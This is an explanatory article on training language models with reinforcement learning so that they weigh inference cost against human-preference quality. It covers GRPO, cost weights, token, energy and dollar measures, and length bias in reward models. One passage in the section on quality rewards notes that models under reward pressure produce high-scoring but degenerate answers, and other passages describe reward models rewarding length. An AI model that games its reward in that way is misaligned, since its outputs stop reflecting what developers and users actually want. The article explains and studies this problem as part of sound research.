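# Training language models to weigh inference cost alongside human preference

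## What it means to train a model on cost as well as quality

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes computing time and electricity that somebody pays for. Developers shape how these models answer through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training on cost as well as quality means that the reward also accounts for the cost of producing the answer.

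A model might solve an algebra problem correctly in 300 tokens on one attempt and in 3,000 on another, where it checks its result by several routes and starts over twice. If the reward measures only whether the final answer is right, both attempts earn 1, and training does not favour the shorter one. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are normally trained this way. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that a correct answer of 50 tokens earns the same reward as a correct answer of 2,000. Ignoring length is expensive because the working accounts for most of the cost of running these models. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) split that cost into prompt, working and final answer, and found that the working made up a median 94.7% of it.

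### Where the quality reward comes from

In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the situation as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action as the next token, and the next situation as the old text with that token added. The reward usually arrives once, after the last token, and covers the whole answer. A 3,000-token answer therefore gets a single number, which doesn't show which tokens were wasted, so the training algorithm has to estimate that by comparing answers.

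The part of the reward that scores the answer itself, the quality reward, comes from one of two places. The older one is human judgement, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People look at two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer, because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. A second network, the reward model, then learns to predict those choices. In the usual version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, it gives each answer a score $r$ such that

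$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only differences between scores are meaningful here. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives rough data sizes for the recipe used around the time of ChatGPT's release: 10,000 examples to teach the model to follow instructions, 100,000 prompts with pairs of answers to train the reward model, and another 100,000 prompts for RL. Reward models of this kind often score answers higher just for being longer, which makes it harder to save tokens.

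The other source is an automatic check, usually called a verifiable reward. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give a reward of 1 if the model's final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Tests can check programming tasks in a similar way. Developers mix the two sources. According to Lambert, the open Tülu 3 recipe follows preference training with a short run on verifiable rewards, while DeepSeek's R1 was trained at length on checkable problems and finished with a stage that combined them with preference reward models for general queries.

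Either kind of reward is a stand-in for what the developer wants, and a model under enough pressure will find answers that score well and read badly. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and readable mathematics with wildly wrong results. The standard guard is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, most often the model as it was before RL began. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: sample an answer from the current model, take the log of its probability under the current model, subtract the log of its probability under the reference, and average over many answers. With $\beta$ as the weight on drift, the usual objective is

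$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\pi$ the policy. This penalty has nothing to do with compute, although it has the same shape as a charge for tokens. If the reference model is long-winded, the drift penalty may even work against shortening, since a terse policy is some distance from it.

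### How GRPO compares answers

Most of the work on cost uses one training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). To know whether a reward of 0.7 is good news, an algorithm needs a baseline for that prompt. Earlier methods often trained a separate critic network to predict one. GRPO, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes it, drops the critic, which is typically as large as the policy, and takes the baseline from a group of answers to the same prompt. If the group has $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the group-relative advantage of answer $i$ is

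$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a limit on how far one update can go.

Suppose the group has four answers to the algebra problem, two right and two wrong, and each token reduces an answer's reward by 0.0001.

| Answer | Tokens | Reward, quality only | Advantage | Reward with charge | Advantage |
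|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 300 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.97 | +1.25 |
| Right, long | 3,000 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.70 | +0.71 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.10 | −0.88 |
| Wrong | 2,000 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.20 | −1.08 |

Training would reinforce both right answers equally if there were no length penalty. The penalty makes it reinforce the shorter one more, though it still reinforces both. The penalty also gives the shorter wrong answer a higher score than the longer one, a side effect that many designs try to avoid.

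### One objective, written two ways

The first way of writing the objective subtracts the cost. If $Q$ is the quality reward and $C$ the cost of producing an answer, the training problem, leaving out the drift penalty, is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[Q(x,y)] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)].$$

The cost weight $\lambda$ sets how much quality the designer will give up to save one unit of cost. It is easy to interpret when $Q$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At $\lambda = 0.0001$ per token, an extra 2,700 tokens carry a penalty of 0.27, so the longer way of answering is worthwhile only on problems where it raises the chance of being right by more than 27 percentage points. That is a high threshold, and if the designer finds it unreasonable, $\lambda$ should be smaller. This calculation is worth doing before any training run.

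$\lambda$ is harder to interpret when quality is measured by a reward model. A gain of 0.27 in score means people prefer the longer answer about 57% of the time, so the same $\lambda$ that looked strict for correctness allows 2,700 extra tokens for a fairly slight preference. The scale of the scores also depends on the reward model, so the same $\lambda$ is half as strict if the scores are spread twice as widely. A value of $\lambda$ from a paper on mathematics is therefore a poor guide to the right value for a chat assistant.

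The second way of writing the objective fixes the cost and maximises quality within it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[Q(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le B.$$

In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this form with a token budget $B$ that applies to the average over all prompts, so an olympiad problem may run far over the budget as long as simple arithmetic stays far enough under it. To train under this constraint, they turn it back into a penalty, $\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C]/B - 1)$, and raise $\lambda$ when a batch of answers exceeds the budget on average and lower it when the average falls short. They describe $\lambda$ as the "effective price of tokens". Because they divide by $B$, $\lambda$ is the penalty for a whole budget's worth of tokens. With their budget of 2,000, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 comes to 0.00005 per token.

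A policy that is optimal under the penalty also solves a constrained problem. Suppose the best policy at some fixed $\lambda$ averages 1,200 tokens. No policy averaging 1,200 tokens or fewer can have higher quality, because it would also have scored higher on the penalised objective. So the first policy is also the best one under a budget of 1,200 tokens. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives its penalty from a constraint in this way and points out that, once $\lambda$ is fixed, the constant term containing the budget does not affect which policy is best. In practice, the designer sets either $\lambda$ or the length budget in advance and finds out the other afterwards. A third variant, in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), minimises length subject to a floor on performance, which suits an operator who has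 promised a certain accuracy and wants to deliver it with as few tokens as possible.

Under GRPO, however, $\lambda$ is not always a reliable exchange rate between accuracy and tokens. If every answer in a group is right, as can happen on an easy prompt, each reward is $1 - \lambda C_i$, the deviation from the mean is $-\lambda(C_i - \bar{C})$, and the standard deviation is $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of the costs. GRPO divides the deviation by the standard deviation, so $\lambda$ cancels and the shortest answer gets the same advantage whether $\lambda$ is large or tiny. $\lambda$ has its intended meaning only in groups that mix right and wrong answers, where differences in correctness account for most of the standard deviation. Lee and colleagues work through similar algebra for groups in which every answer is wrong, and trace some of the training collapses they observed to it.

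Researchers also disagree about what the cost term is for. Liu and colleagues criticise fixed length penalties because the penalised objective differs from the true task reward, so optimising it can produce a worse policy. *Length Value Model* (2026) puts this more carefully, saying that a length term generally changes the goal unless efficient generation is part of it. For an operator who pays for every token, efficiency plainly is part of the goal, and losing a little accuracy for a large saving is a success. The criticism is stronger when researchers present the penalty as a way to remove waste without losing accuracy. Arora and Zanette argue that shortening need not reduce accuracy in an idealised setting, where the policy can put any probability on any answer and every prompt has a correct answer within reach. Real models are not in that setting, so researchers need to measure whether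 a given saving reduced accuracy.

### How the problem arose

Limiting output length became urgent in 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and then other reasoning models began to write much longer outputs. The best-documented case is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained with GRPO and rule-based rewards that did not penalize length. Its answers grew steadily during training, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, while its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Growth that brings such gains is hardly waste, though the same researchers concede that the finished R1 still overthinks simple questions. Length penalties followed almost at once. In February 2025, Arora and Zanette already cited two concurrent efforts, Kimi k1.5 and O1-Pruner.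 Their own 7-billion-parameter model used about half the tokens on grade-school problems at similar accuracy, 30% fewer on the harder MATH set with a 1% loss, and 16% fewer on AIME with slightly higher accuracy. By July, a survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), could classify many such penalties, including some that adjust to the model's accuracy and some that follow a length stated in the prompt. In October, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, reported cutting output length by over 70% with the simplest penalty, truncating answers at a limit, after they fixed problems in the surrounding RL procedure. Most of this work rewards checked correctness, very often in mathematics. Far fewer studies combine a token penalty with a model of human preference.

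### Two neighbouring problems

Some similarly named research is about reducing the energy used by RL training itself. In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) built a controller that lowers the clock speed of the graphics processors (GPUs) during phases of training that gain little from running fast. It cut GPU energy per training token by up to 16.9% with a modest loss of speed. The controller leaves the reward unchanged, so it adds no incentive for shorter answers once the model is in use. However, generating answers takes up a large part of the energy of an RL run, so a policy that learns to be brief also reduces the energy needed for the rest of its training. Faster serving software and lower-precision weights instead reduce the cost of each token, and Arora and Zanette note that operators can combine them with a policy that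 uses fewer tokens.

The other related approach is easier to confuse with this one, because it does change the reward and does consider inference. Many systems don't show the user the model's first answer. They may instead use best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A model trained to give one good answer may not be the best model for that procedure, and one with more varied answers might do better. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains for the procedure directly. It proves that the best policy for a known decoding procedure solves an ordinary RLHF problem with a transformed reward. In practice, it replaces each answer's score with the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that it beats, applies a function chosen for the procedure, and then runs RL with the usual KL penalty. This improved win rates by 3–8% in tests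 with best-of-N and the related worst-of-N. The objective contains a win rate and a KL term, but no term for compute, so it doesn't penalize the roughly 32 times as much compute needed to sample 32 answers instead of one. Such a penalty could be added, but InfAlign as published takes the procedure and the compute it uses as given.

### What "cost" usually means

Most of these papers measure hardware cost by counting tokens. Arora and Zanette open with operating losses, waiting times and carbon emissions, but then penalise length. *LACONIC* also sets its budget in tokens, although the budget is meant to reflect latency and computing resources. *LiveK12Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on school examinations, calls token-based measures the established convention and defends them because each generated token takes one pass through the model and is billed as one unit. *Language-Conditioned Token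 and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a stricter view, describing tokens as "workload units, not universal compute units" and calling for separate measurements of time and energy. The convention is reasonable for one model on one server, since an answer with fewer tokens will nearly always cost less to generate. It is unreliable for comparisons between different models, machines or serving methods. A reported 50% cut in "inference cost" is a 50% cut in tokens unless the paper gives seconds or joules.

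## Choosing which cost to measure: tokens, time, energy or money

Cutting an answer from 2,000 tokens to 1,000 can reduce its inference cost by less than half or by more than half, depending on what the hardware was doing while it generated the answer. To choose a sensible cost term, a designer needs to know roughly what a GPU does to produce a token.

### Prompt processing and decoding

Inference has two stages. In prompt processing, or prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, with a full pass through the model for each token. Each pass requires the GPU to move the model's weights (the billions of numbers it learned in training) from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Arithmetic usually limits the speed of prompt processing, because one transfer of the weights is used for thousands of tokens. Decoding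 uses each transfer for only one token per user, so memory traffic usually limits its speed.

Engineers estimate the time with the roofline model, which Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs*, write as

$$\text{time} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right).$$

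The estimate is a lower limit, because it assumes that arithmetic and memory transfers overlap perfectly and that both run at full speed.

Decoding also has to read the KV cache, which stores intermediate results (called keys and values) for all the earlier tokens. The model needs these results to choose each new token, and it stores them so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows by a fixed amount with every token, and each decoding step reads all of it.

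### A worked example

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters at 2 bytes (16 bits) each, so its weights take up 16 GB. An Nvidia A100 with 80 GB of memory can move about 2 TB per second and perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. When it generates text for a single user, reading the weights takes at least 8 ms per token, while the arithmetic takes 0.05 ms at about two operations per parameter. Processing a prompt of 2,000 tokens requires 2,000 times as much arithmetic, which takes about 0.1 seconds, but the GPU still has to read the weights only once.

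The energy figures are just as lopsided. *Exstill* (2026), a paper proposing a rival processor, measured a 1.7-billion-parameter model serving one user on an Nvidia B300 and attributed less than 0.1% of each token's energy to arithmetic. The processor's designers benefit if GPUs look wasteful, but the figure is in line with the estimate above.

For the cache, Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gives the standard formula. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, and at 2 bytes per number each token of text adds

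$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB},$$

where the first 2 covers one key and one value. With 32 users at 8,000 tokens each, the cache comes to about 34 GB. Each decoding step reads that and the 16 GB of weights, about 50 GB in all, and produces 32 tokens.

| Load on the server | Data read per step | Wait for the next token | Server time per token |
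|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user, 8,000 tokens of context | 17 GB | 8.5 ms | 8.5 ms |
| 32 users, 500 tokens each | 18 GB | 9 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 32 users, 8,000 tokens each | 50 GB | 25 ms | 0.8 ms |

Serving several users in the same step is called batching. In the last row, each user waits about three times as long for a token as the lone user does, while the server spends an eleventh of the time on each token it produces. Latency, the time one user waits, is worse, but throughput, the number of tokens the server produces per second for all users, is much higher. Anyone defining a cost term based on time has to specify whether it measures latency or throughput.

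In Verma's measurements, batching cut the cost per output token by a factor of 127 on the same model and chip. On an Nvidia H100 rented at $4 an hour, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model produced 140 tokens per second when it handled one request at a time, which works out to $7.96 of GPU time per million output tokens. With continuous batching, where the server starts a new request whenever one finishes, it produced 17,686 tokens per second, at $0.063 per million.

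Batching also reduces energy per token, by an amount that depends on the starting point. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026) measured a 28- to 32-fold drop between light load and saturation. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that larger batches could cut energy per token three- to fivefold, but with a longer wait between tokens.

Memory limits how many requests a server can process at once. Verma found that a server running a 14-billion-parameter model had room for 245,088 tokens of cache, enough for 119 requests of 2,048 tokens but only 7 of 32,768. When a model writes very long answers, fewer of them can share each reading of the weights, so each token takes more energy. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, observed this when they let four reasoning models write up to 128,000 tokens. As the answers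 grew, the number running at once fell to between 19% and 37% of its initial level, while the GPUs drew nearly as much power as before. Tokens at the end of the longest answers took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as tokens in the first 8,000.

### Why a fixed price per token is only a proxy

If a server handles $n$ users at once, the data it moves for one user's next token is

$$\frac{W}{n} + K(t),$$

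where $W$ is the size of the weights and $K(t)$ is that user's cache after $t$ tokens. Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *Token-as-a-Utility*, use this formula to prove that no meter can charge for each request separately, ignore whatever else the server is doing, and still match the resources used exactly. The proof is short. Serve several identical requests together, then serve them one at a time. A meter that ignores the other traffic gives the same bill both times, but the second run reads the weights many more times. For one model, card and context length, they calculate that an output token costs 22.5 times as much when a user is alone as when 70 share the server.

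By the same formula, the data moved per token grows as the answer gets longer. In the 32-user example, each user's share of the weights is 0.5 GB per token, and the user's own cache passes that size after about 3,800 tokens. Ignoring the prompt, an answer of 10,000 tokens moves about 20 times as much data as one of 1,000. *Kinetics* (2025) and *Energy-Aware Routing to Large Reasoning Models* (2026) both include the quadratic growth in cache reads in their cost models. This growth hardly matters for a lone user, because the weights take up 16 GB and the ten-thousandth token moves only about 8% more data than the first.

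A constant penalty per token therefore tends to be too small for very long answers on a busy server. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with a penalty on low-confidence tokens in answers that overran a length limit. The average answer on their test problems fell 76%, from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, and accuracy rose from 61.9% to 62.7%. On the example server with 32 users, shortening an answer by that much would cut the data moved for it by about 85%.

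### The candidate measures

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Noise and availability in training | Use on other hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | Number of tokens written | Context length, batch size, model size, prompt, tools | No noise; free | Same count everywhere, for one tokenizer |
| Arithmetic operations | Length and model size | Memory traffic | No noise; a formula gives it | Same count everywhere |
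| Critical path | Sequential steps when parts of an answer run in parallel | Total work across the parts | No noise; needs a record of what ran in parallel | Mostly carries over |
| Seconds | Actual waiting time, including tools | Energy, and the delay one request causes others | Noisy; needs a controlled load | Carries over poorly |
| Joules | Electricity | Waiting time; cooling and other equipment, unless metered | Noisy; needs a power reading and a rule for dividing it among requests | Size changes, ranking of models mostly holds |
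| Dollars | The customer's bill, including the prompt | Resources behind the price | No noise once prices are fixed | Depends on the price list |

Counting arithmetic operations adds little to counting tokens when training a single model. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) uses the common approximation of two operations per parameter per token, so for a fixed model the count is the number of tokens times a constant, which the designer can absorb into $\lambda$. Counting operations becomes useful when choosing between models of different sizes, but it leaves out the memory traffic that dominates decoding, so *Kinetics* adds a term for reading the cache.

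A waiting user cares about seconds, but response time depends on the other requests on the server. In *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026) had two small models generate eight answers to each problem, either in one batch or one after another. The number of tokens differed by no more than 1%, but generating the answers one after another took 4.6 to 4.9 times as much GPU energy, and the slowest 5% of problems took at least 5.8 to 6.1 times as long. A token-based cost term would give both schedules nearly the same score. A term based on the critical path, the length of the longest sequential chain of tokens, would distinguish them.

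Joules are hard to assign to a single answer. GPUs have an energy counter, but it covers the whole chip and updates only periodically. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (2026) used measurements that each covered at least 200 output tokens, about two seconds of decoding, and repeated every setting ten times. An RL run that generates hundreds of answers in the same batch can't do that for each answer. It would have to divide the batch's energy by some rule, or use joules for a coarser decision, as *Measured Joules, Learned Routes* (2026) does in training a router on measured energy. The result also depends on which hardware is metered. Yang and Armour metered only the GPUs, and they cite Google's finding that total serving energy is about 1.7 times what its active accelerators use.

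An energy-based cost term should measure the energy of the whole answer rather than energy per token, which a model can lower by writing more. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports tests of a 1-billion-parameter model with a 4,000-token context. Lengthening the output from 10 tokens to 512 reduced energy per output token from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, but total energy for the batch rose fivefold, from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules.

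Dollars are the right unit for a customer of a commercial model, and output tokens can account for only a small part of the bill. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Astra as $10 per million new input tokens, $1 per million cached ones (text the server has already processed) and $50 per million output tokens. One set of agent runs on StarCraft scenarios cost an average of $17.13 per scenario. At those prices, output tokens account for about $3.08 of that and re-reading cached history for $12.59. A penalty on output length would directly affect less than a fifth of the bill.

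Prices are also an imperfect guide to resource use. Aun and colleagues found that a cached prompt token took 58% of the resources of a fresh one when the answer ran to 420 tokens, because decoding still has to read it at every step, but the vendor rates they cite for cached tokens are 5% to 10% of the normal input price. A model with a lower price per token can also lead to a higher bill if it writes far more.

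### Why most training runs count tokens

The token count is known as soon as an answer ends, and it does not depend on how busy the server is. It also stays the same when the developer moves the model to another chip, which is useful because the machines that generate answers during training are often not the ones that will serve customers.

GRPO makes noise in the cost more damaging. As the algebra showed, when every answer in a group is correct, the group-relative advantage depends only on differences in cost, however small. Suppose a group has four correct answers of equal length, and chance variation in server load makes them take 20.0, 20.2, 20.4 and 20.6 seconds. If the cost term measures seconds, their advantages run from +1.34 to −1.34, exactly as they would if the answers had taken 20, 40, 60 and 80 seconds. Training would then reinforce the first answer and discourage the last because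 of server load alone. If the cost term measured tokens, all four would get the same advantage.

Across 86 open-weight models, Yang and Armour found that ranking by tokens generated put 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use. Two Gemma models that wrote almost the same number of tokens differed in energy use by a factor of 23. This evidence against token counts matters less for training with GRPO, which compares answers from one model to one prompt. Token counts rank those answers correctly as long as the number of users stays the same, even if they get the size of the gaps wrong. Measured energy has an advantage for choosing between models, because their ranking stayed almost the same across four hardware platforms, even though moving between platforms changed their energy use by a factor of 0.5 to 2.2.

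Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, cause a similar difficulty. Aun and colleagues found that Tamil text takes 7.65 times as many tokens as the same content in English under Llama 3's tokenizer, but only 1.47 times as many under Gemma 3's. With a fixed $\lambda$, a Llama model would incur several times the penalty for the same content in Tamil. The extra tokens do require more computation, but a designer may not want Tamil speakers to get more compressed answers as a result. The effect can be minor in comparisons on English or Chinese school questions. *LiveK12Bench* found that prompt lengths differed by less than 9% across the tokenizers it used, while the amount the models wrote differed roughly fivefold.

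A designer who wants to track hardware use more closely, without measurement noise, could penalize a calculated quantity such as $aL + bL^2$ for an answer of $L$ tokens. The first term would account for the weights and the second for the growing cache, and the designer could set both coefficients from a few measurements on the target server. Aun and colleagues' metering unit has terms of this kind, but they designed it for billing, so its value as a training reward is untested.

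### How token savings compare with measured savings

On some systems, the token count predicts time and energy very well. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) fitted a straight line to response times from DeepSeek's commercial service and found that token counts explained 99.9% of the variation. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) also found that time and energy grew roughly in line with tokens on small models. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), switching on a model's thinking mode produced 75% more tokens per AIME problem but changed energy per token by less than 0.4%. The formula predicts these results when the cache is small compared with the weights.

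Studies that shortened the reasoning mostly report smaller savings in time than in tokens. In *Shorthand for Thought* (2026), the two were similar, as fine-tuned models wrote 6–12% fewer tokens and took about 10.5% less time. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) trained models to compress their reasoning to a requested fraction. At a setting of one half, they ran 1.22 to 1.43 times as fast, which saved 18–30% of the time. *INTACT* (2026) replaced some written reasoning with a computed prefix. The model wrote 65 fewer tokens per problem, about a quarter of the total, but latency fell by only 19% because producing the prefix took time and each remaining token became slightly slower.

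The gap between tokens saved and time saved widens when a method moves work out of the output. In the *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026), a recommendation model that reasoned in internal vectors cut its output by 95.7%, from 2,840 tokens to 122, but finished only 3.46 times as fast. If time had fallen in proportion to tokens, it would have finished about 23 times as fast. Prompt compression can also save a smaller share of energy than of tokens. In a test on a 1.1-billion-parameter model described in *Compression Method Matters* (2026), it cut total tokens by 17.4% but energy by only 4.8%.

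When a model uses tools, it can generate fewer tokens but take longer. *AlphaDiana* (2026) compared a Qwen model answering AIME problems directly with the same model inside OpenCode, a system that lets it run code. With OpenCode, the model used 24.6% fewer output tokens but took 49.6% longer. The measured time included tool execution and scheduling as well as the model's own work. A token penalty in such a system could teach the model to replace quick text with slow tool calls.

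Only one of these comparisons involves a model trained by RL to reason briefly. In *DRT*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to reason in compact symbolic notes. The reward combined correctness, a judge model's assessment of the steps and a penalty for wordy formatting. The researchers report that the trained model used 5.5 times fewer tokens than the original. On an A100 handling 64 requests at once, the average time per request fell from 57.3 seconds for the original model with standard prompting to 11.6 seconds for the trained one, a 4.9-fold improvement, and throughput rose 4.6-fold.

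Their tests also show that average latency can hide low throughput. Two rival methods for shortening reasoning had similar average latencies, 15.6 and 16.2 seconds, but the first completed 2.5 requests per second and the second 5.8. Xu and colleagues blame occasional very long, repetitive answers from the first method, which held up the batches they ran in. An average token budget like *LACONIC*'s does not rule out such answers, so an operator who cares about throughput should also track the longest answers.

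## Human preference and the length of answers

Without a cost term, a quality reward based on human comparisons often favours long answers. Annotators usually compare two finished texts, so they don't wait while the model writes or pay for the tokens. For them, an extra paragraph only adds reading time. Their choices therefore carry almost no information about inference cost, and a reward model trained on them can learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

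Preference data may favour longer answers only mildly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to questions), 59.6% in Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD (synthetic dialogue preferences). Reward models trained on these pairs relied on length far more heavily. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Throughout training, the reward models stayed close to undecided on most pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length.

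### How much of RLHF's gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models against these reward models with PPO, an older RL algorithm that uses a critic. To find the source of the extra reward, they grouped answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain remained after they controlled for length.

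They also replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores content:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target length. A panel of language models, standing in for human annotators, compared the results with the model's answers before RL.

| Dataset | Tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
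|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The simulated annotators may have favoured length, but that can't be the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer texts than length-only training did on WebGPT and RLCD, yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Length-only training also did worse without the KL penalty. The researchers suspect that this penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition and pushed it towards more descriptive text.

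A length penalty did not fix these runs. On WebGPT and Stack, it stopped the reward from rising at all. On RLCD, it cut answers to 72 tokens, but they were preferred to ordinary PPO's answers in only 44% of comparisons. The runs used small models from 2023 with weak reward models (the WebGPT one agreed with annotators 61.5% of the time), so the numbers shouldn't be applied to current systems.

### Current reward models and judges

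Some newer reward models have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. Each model chose between a wrong answer and a right one, and the right one came in a concise version (171 words on average) and a padded version (477 words). An unbiased model would pick the right answer equally often in both cases. An older model built on DeBERTa did much better when the right answer was padded, and performed at chance when it was concise. Several newer models did worse when the right answer was padded, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward verbosity, and seem to have overcorrected.

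Studies differ on whether language models used as judges prefer longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) audited 21 judges on the chat benchmark MT-Bench and measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 for each, though it warns against generalising beyond that set-up. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of decided pairs, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones.

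These results may conflict less than they seem to. A longer summary can cover more of the article, so the 74% figure probably reflects both bias and a reasonable preference for coverage. To check a particular reward model for length bias, a designer should test it on pairs that differ only in padding, as Fein and colleagues did.

### Removing length from the quality reward

One remedy is to balance the training data. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes grouping preference pairs by their difference in length and equalising the number of pairs in each group in which the longer answer won and lost. Singhal and colleagues tried a similar method with uneven results. On Stack, it produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before RL, which beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was right on only 52.6% of pairs, and on RLCD the correlation with length barely fell.

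*ODIN* (2024) changes the reward model instead. It gives one network two outputs, a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$, and trains their sum to predict human choices. An extra loss,

$$|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch and $L$ is now the answer's length, pushes everything related to length into $r_L$. RL then uses $r_Q$ alone. The correlation between quality score and length came out at −0.03, and accuracy on held-out preferences slipped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Policies trained on $r_Q$ also beat policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty, both when GPT-4 judged answers of similar length and in a small study with eight students.

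The separation was less complete than the correlation suggests. ODIN's scores matched people's preferences 82.4% of the time when people had preferred the longer answer, but only 45.4% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so ODIN must have scored the longer answer higher in about 73%, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. A correlation pooled over many prompts can be zero while the score still favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt. This matters for GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a later method that had the lowest length correlation of those compared on the benchmark RM-Bench, but it was still 0.468.

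Developers can also correct the scores of a finished reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They fit a smooth curve of score against length over a large set of scored answers, giving most weight at each length to answers of similar length, and subtract the curve's value from each score. Across 33 reward models, this raised results on the RewardBench benchmark by an average of 3.11 points, and calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one CPU.

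The method makes the strong assumption that longer answers are no better on average than shorter ones. Where longer answers are better, the curve includes some of that quality, and subtracting the curve removes it from the reward. Fein and colleagues avoid part of this problem by changing the model's internal activations. They subtract the average activations for concise correct answers from the average for padded correct answers to the same questions, which gives a direction that they remove from the activations before the model computes a score. Because both sets of answers are correct, the direction mostly reflects padding. The correction reduced the bias both in models that favored verbose answers and in models that penalized them.

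### Why a debiased reward still needs a cost term

A reward model without length bias gives the same score to two equally good answers of 300 and 600 tokens, and adding a cost term makes the 300-token answer score higher. Correcting for length bias and adding a cost term look alike in practice because both can subtract something proportional to length, and a designer who confuses them will misinterpret $\lambda$.

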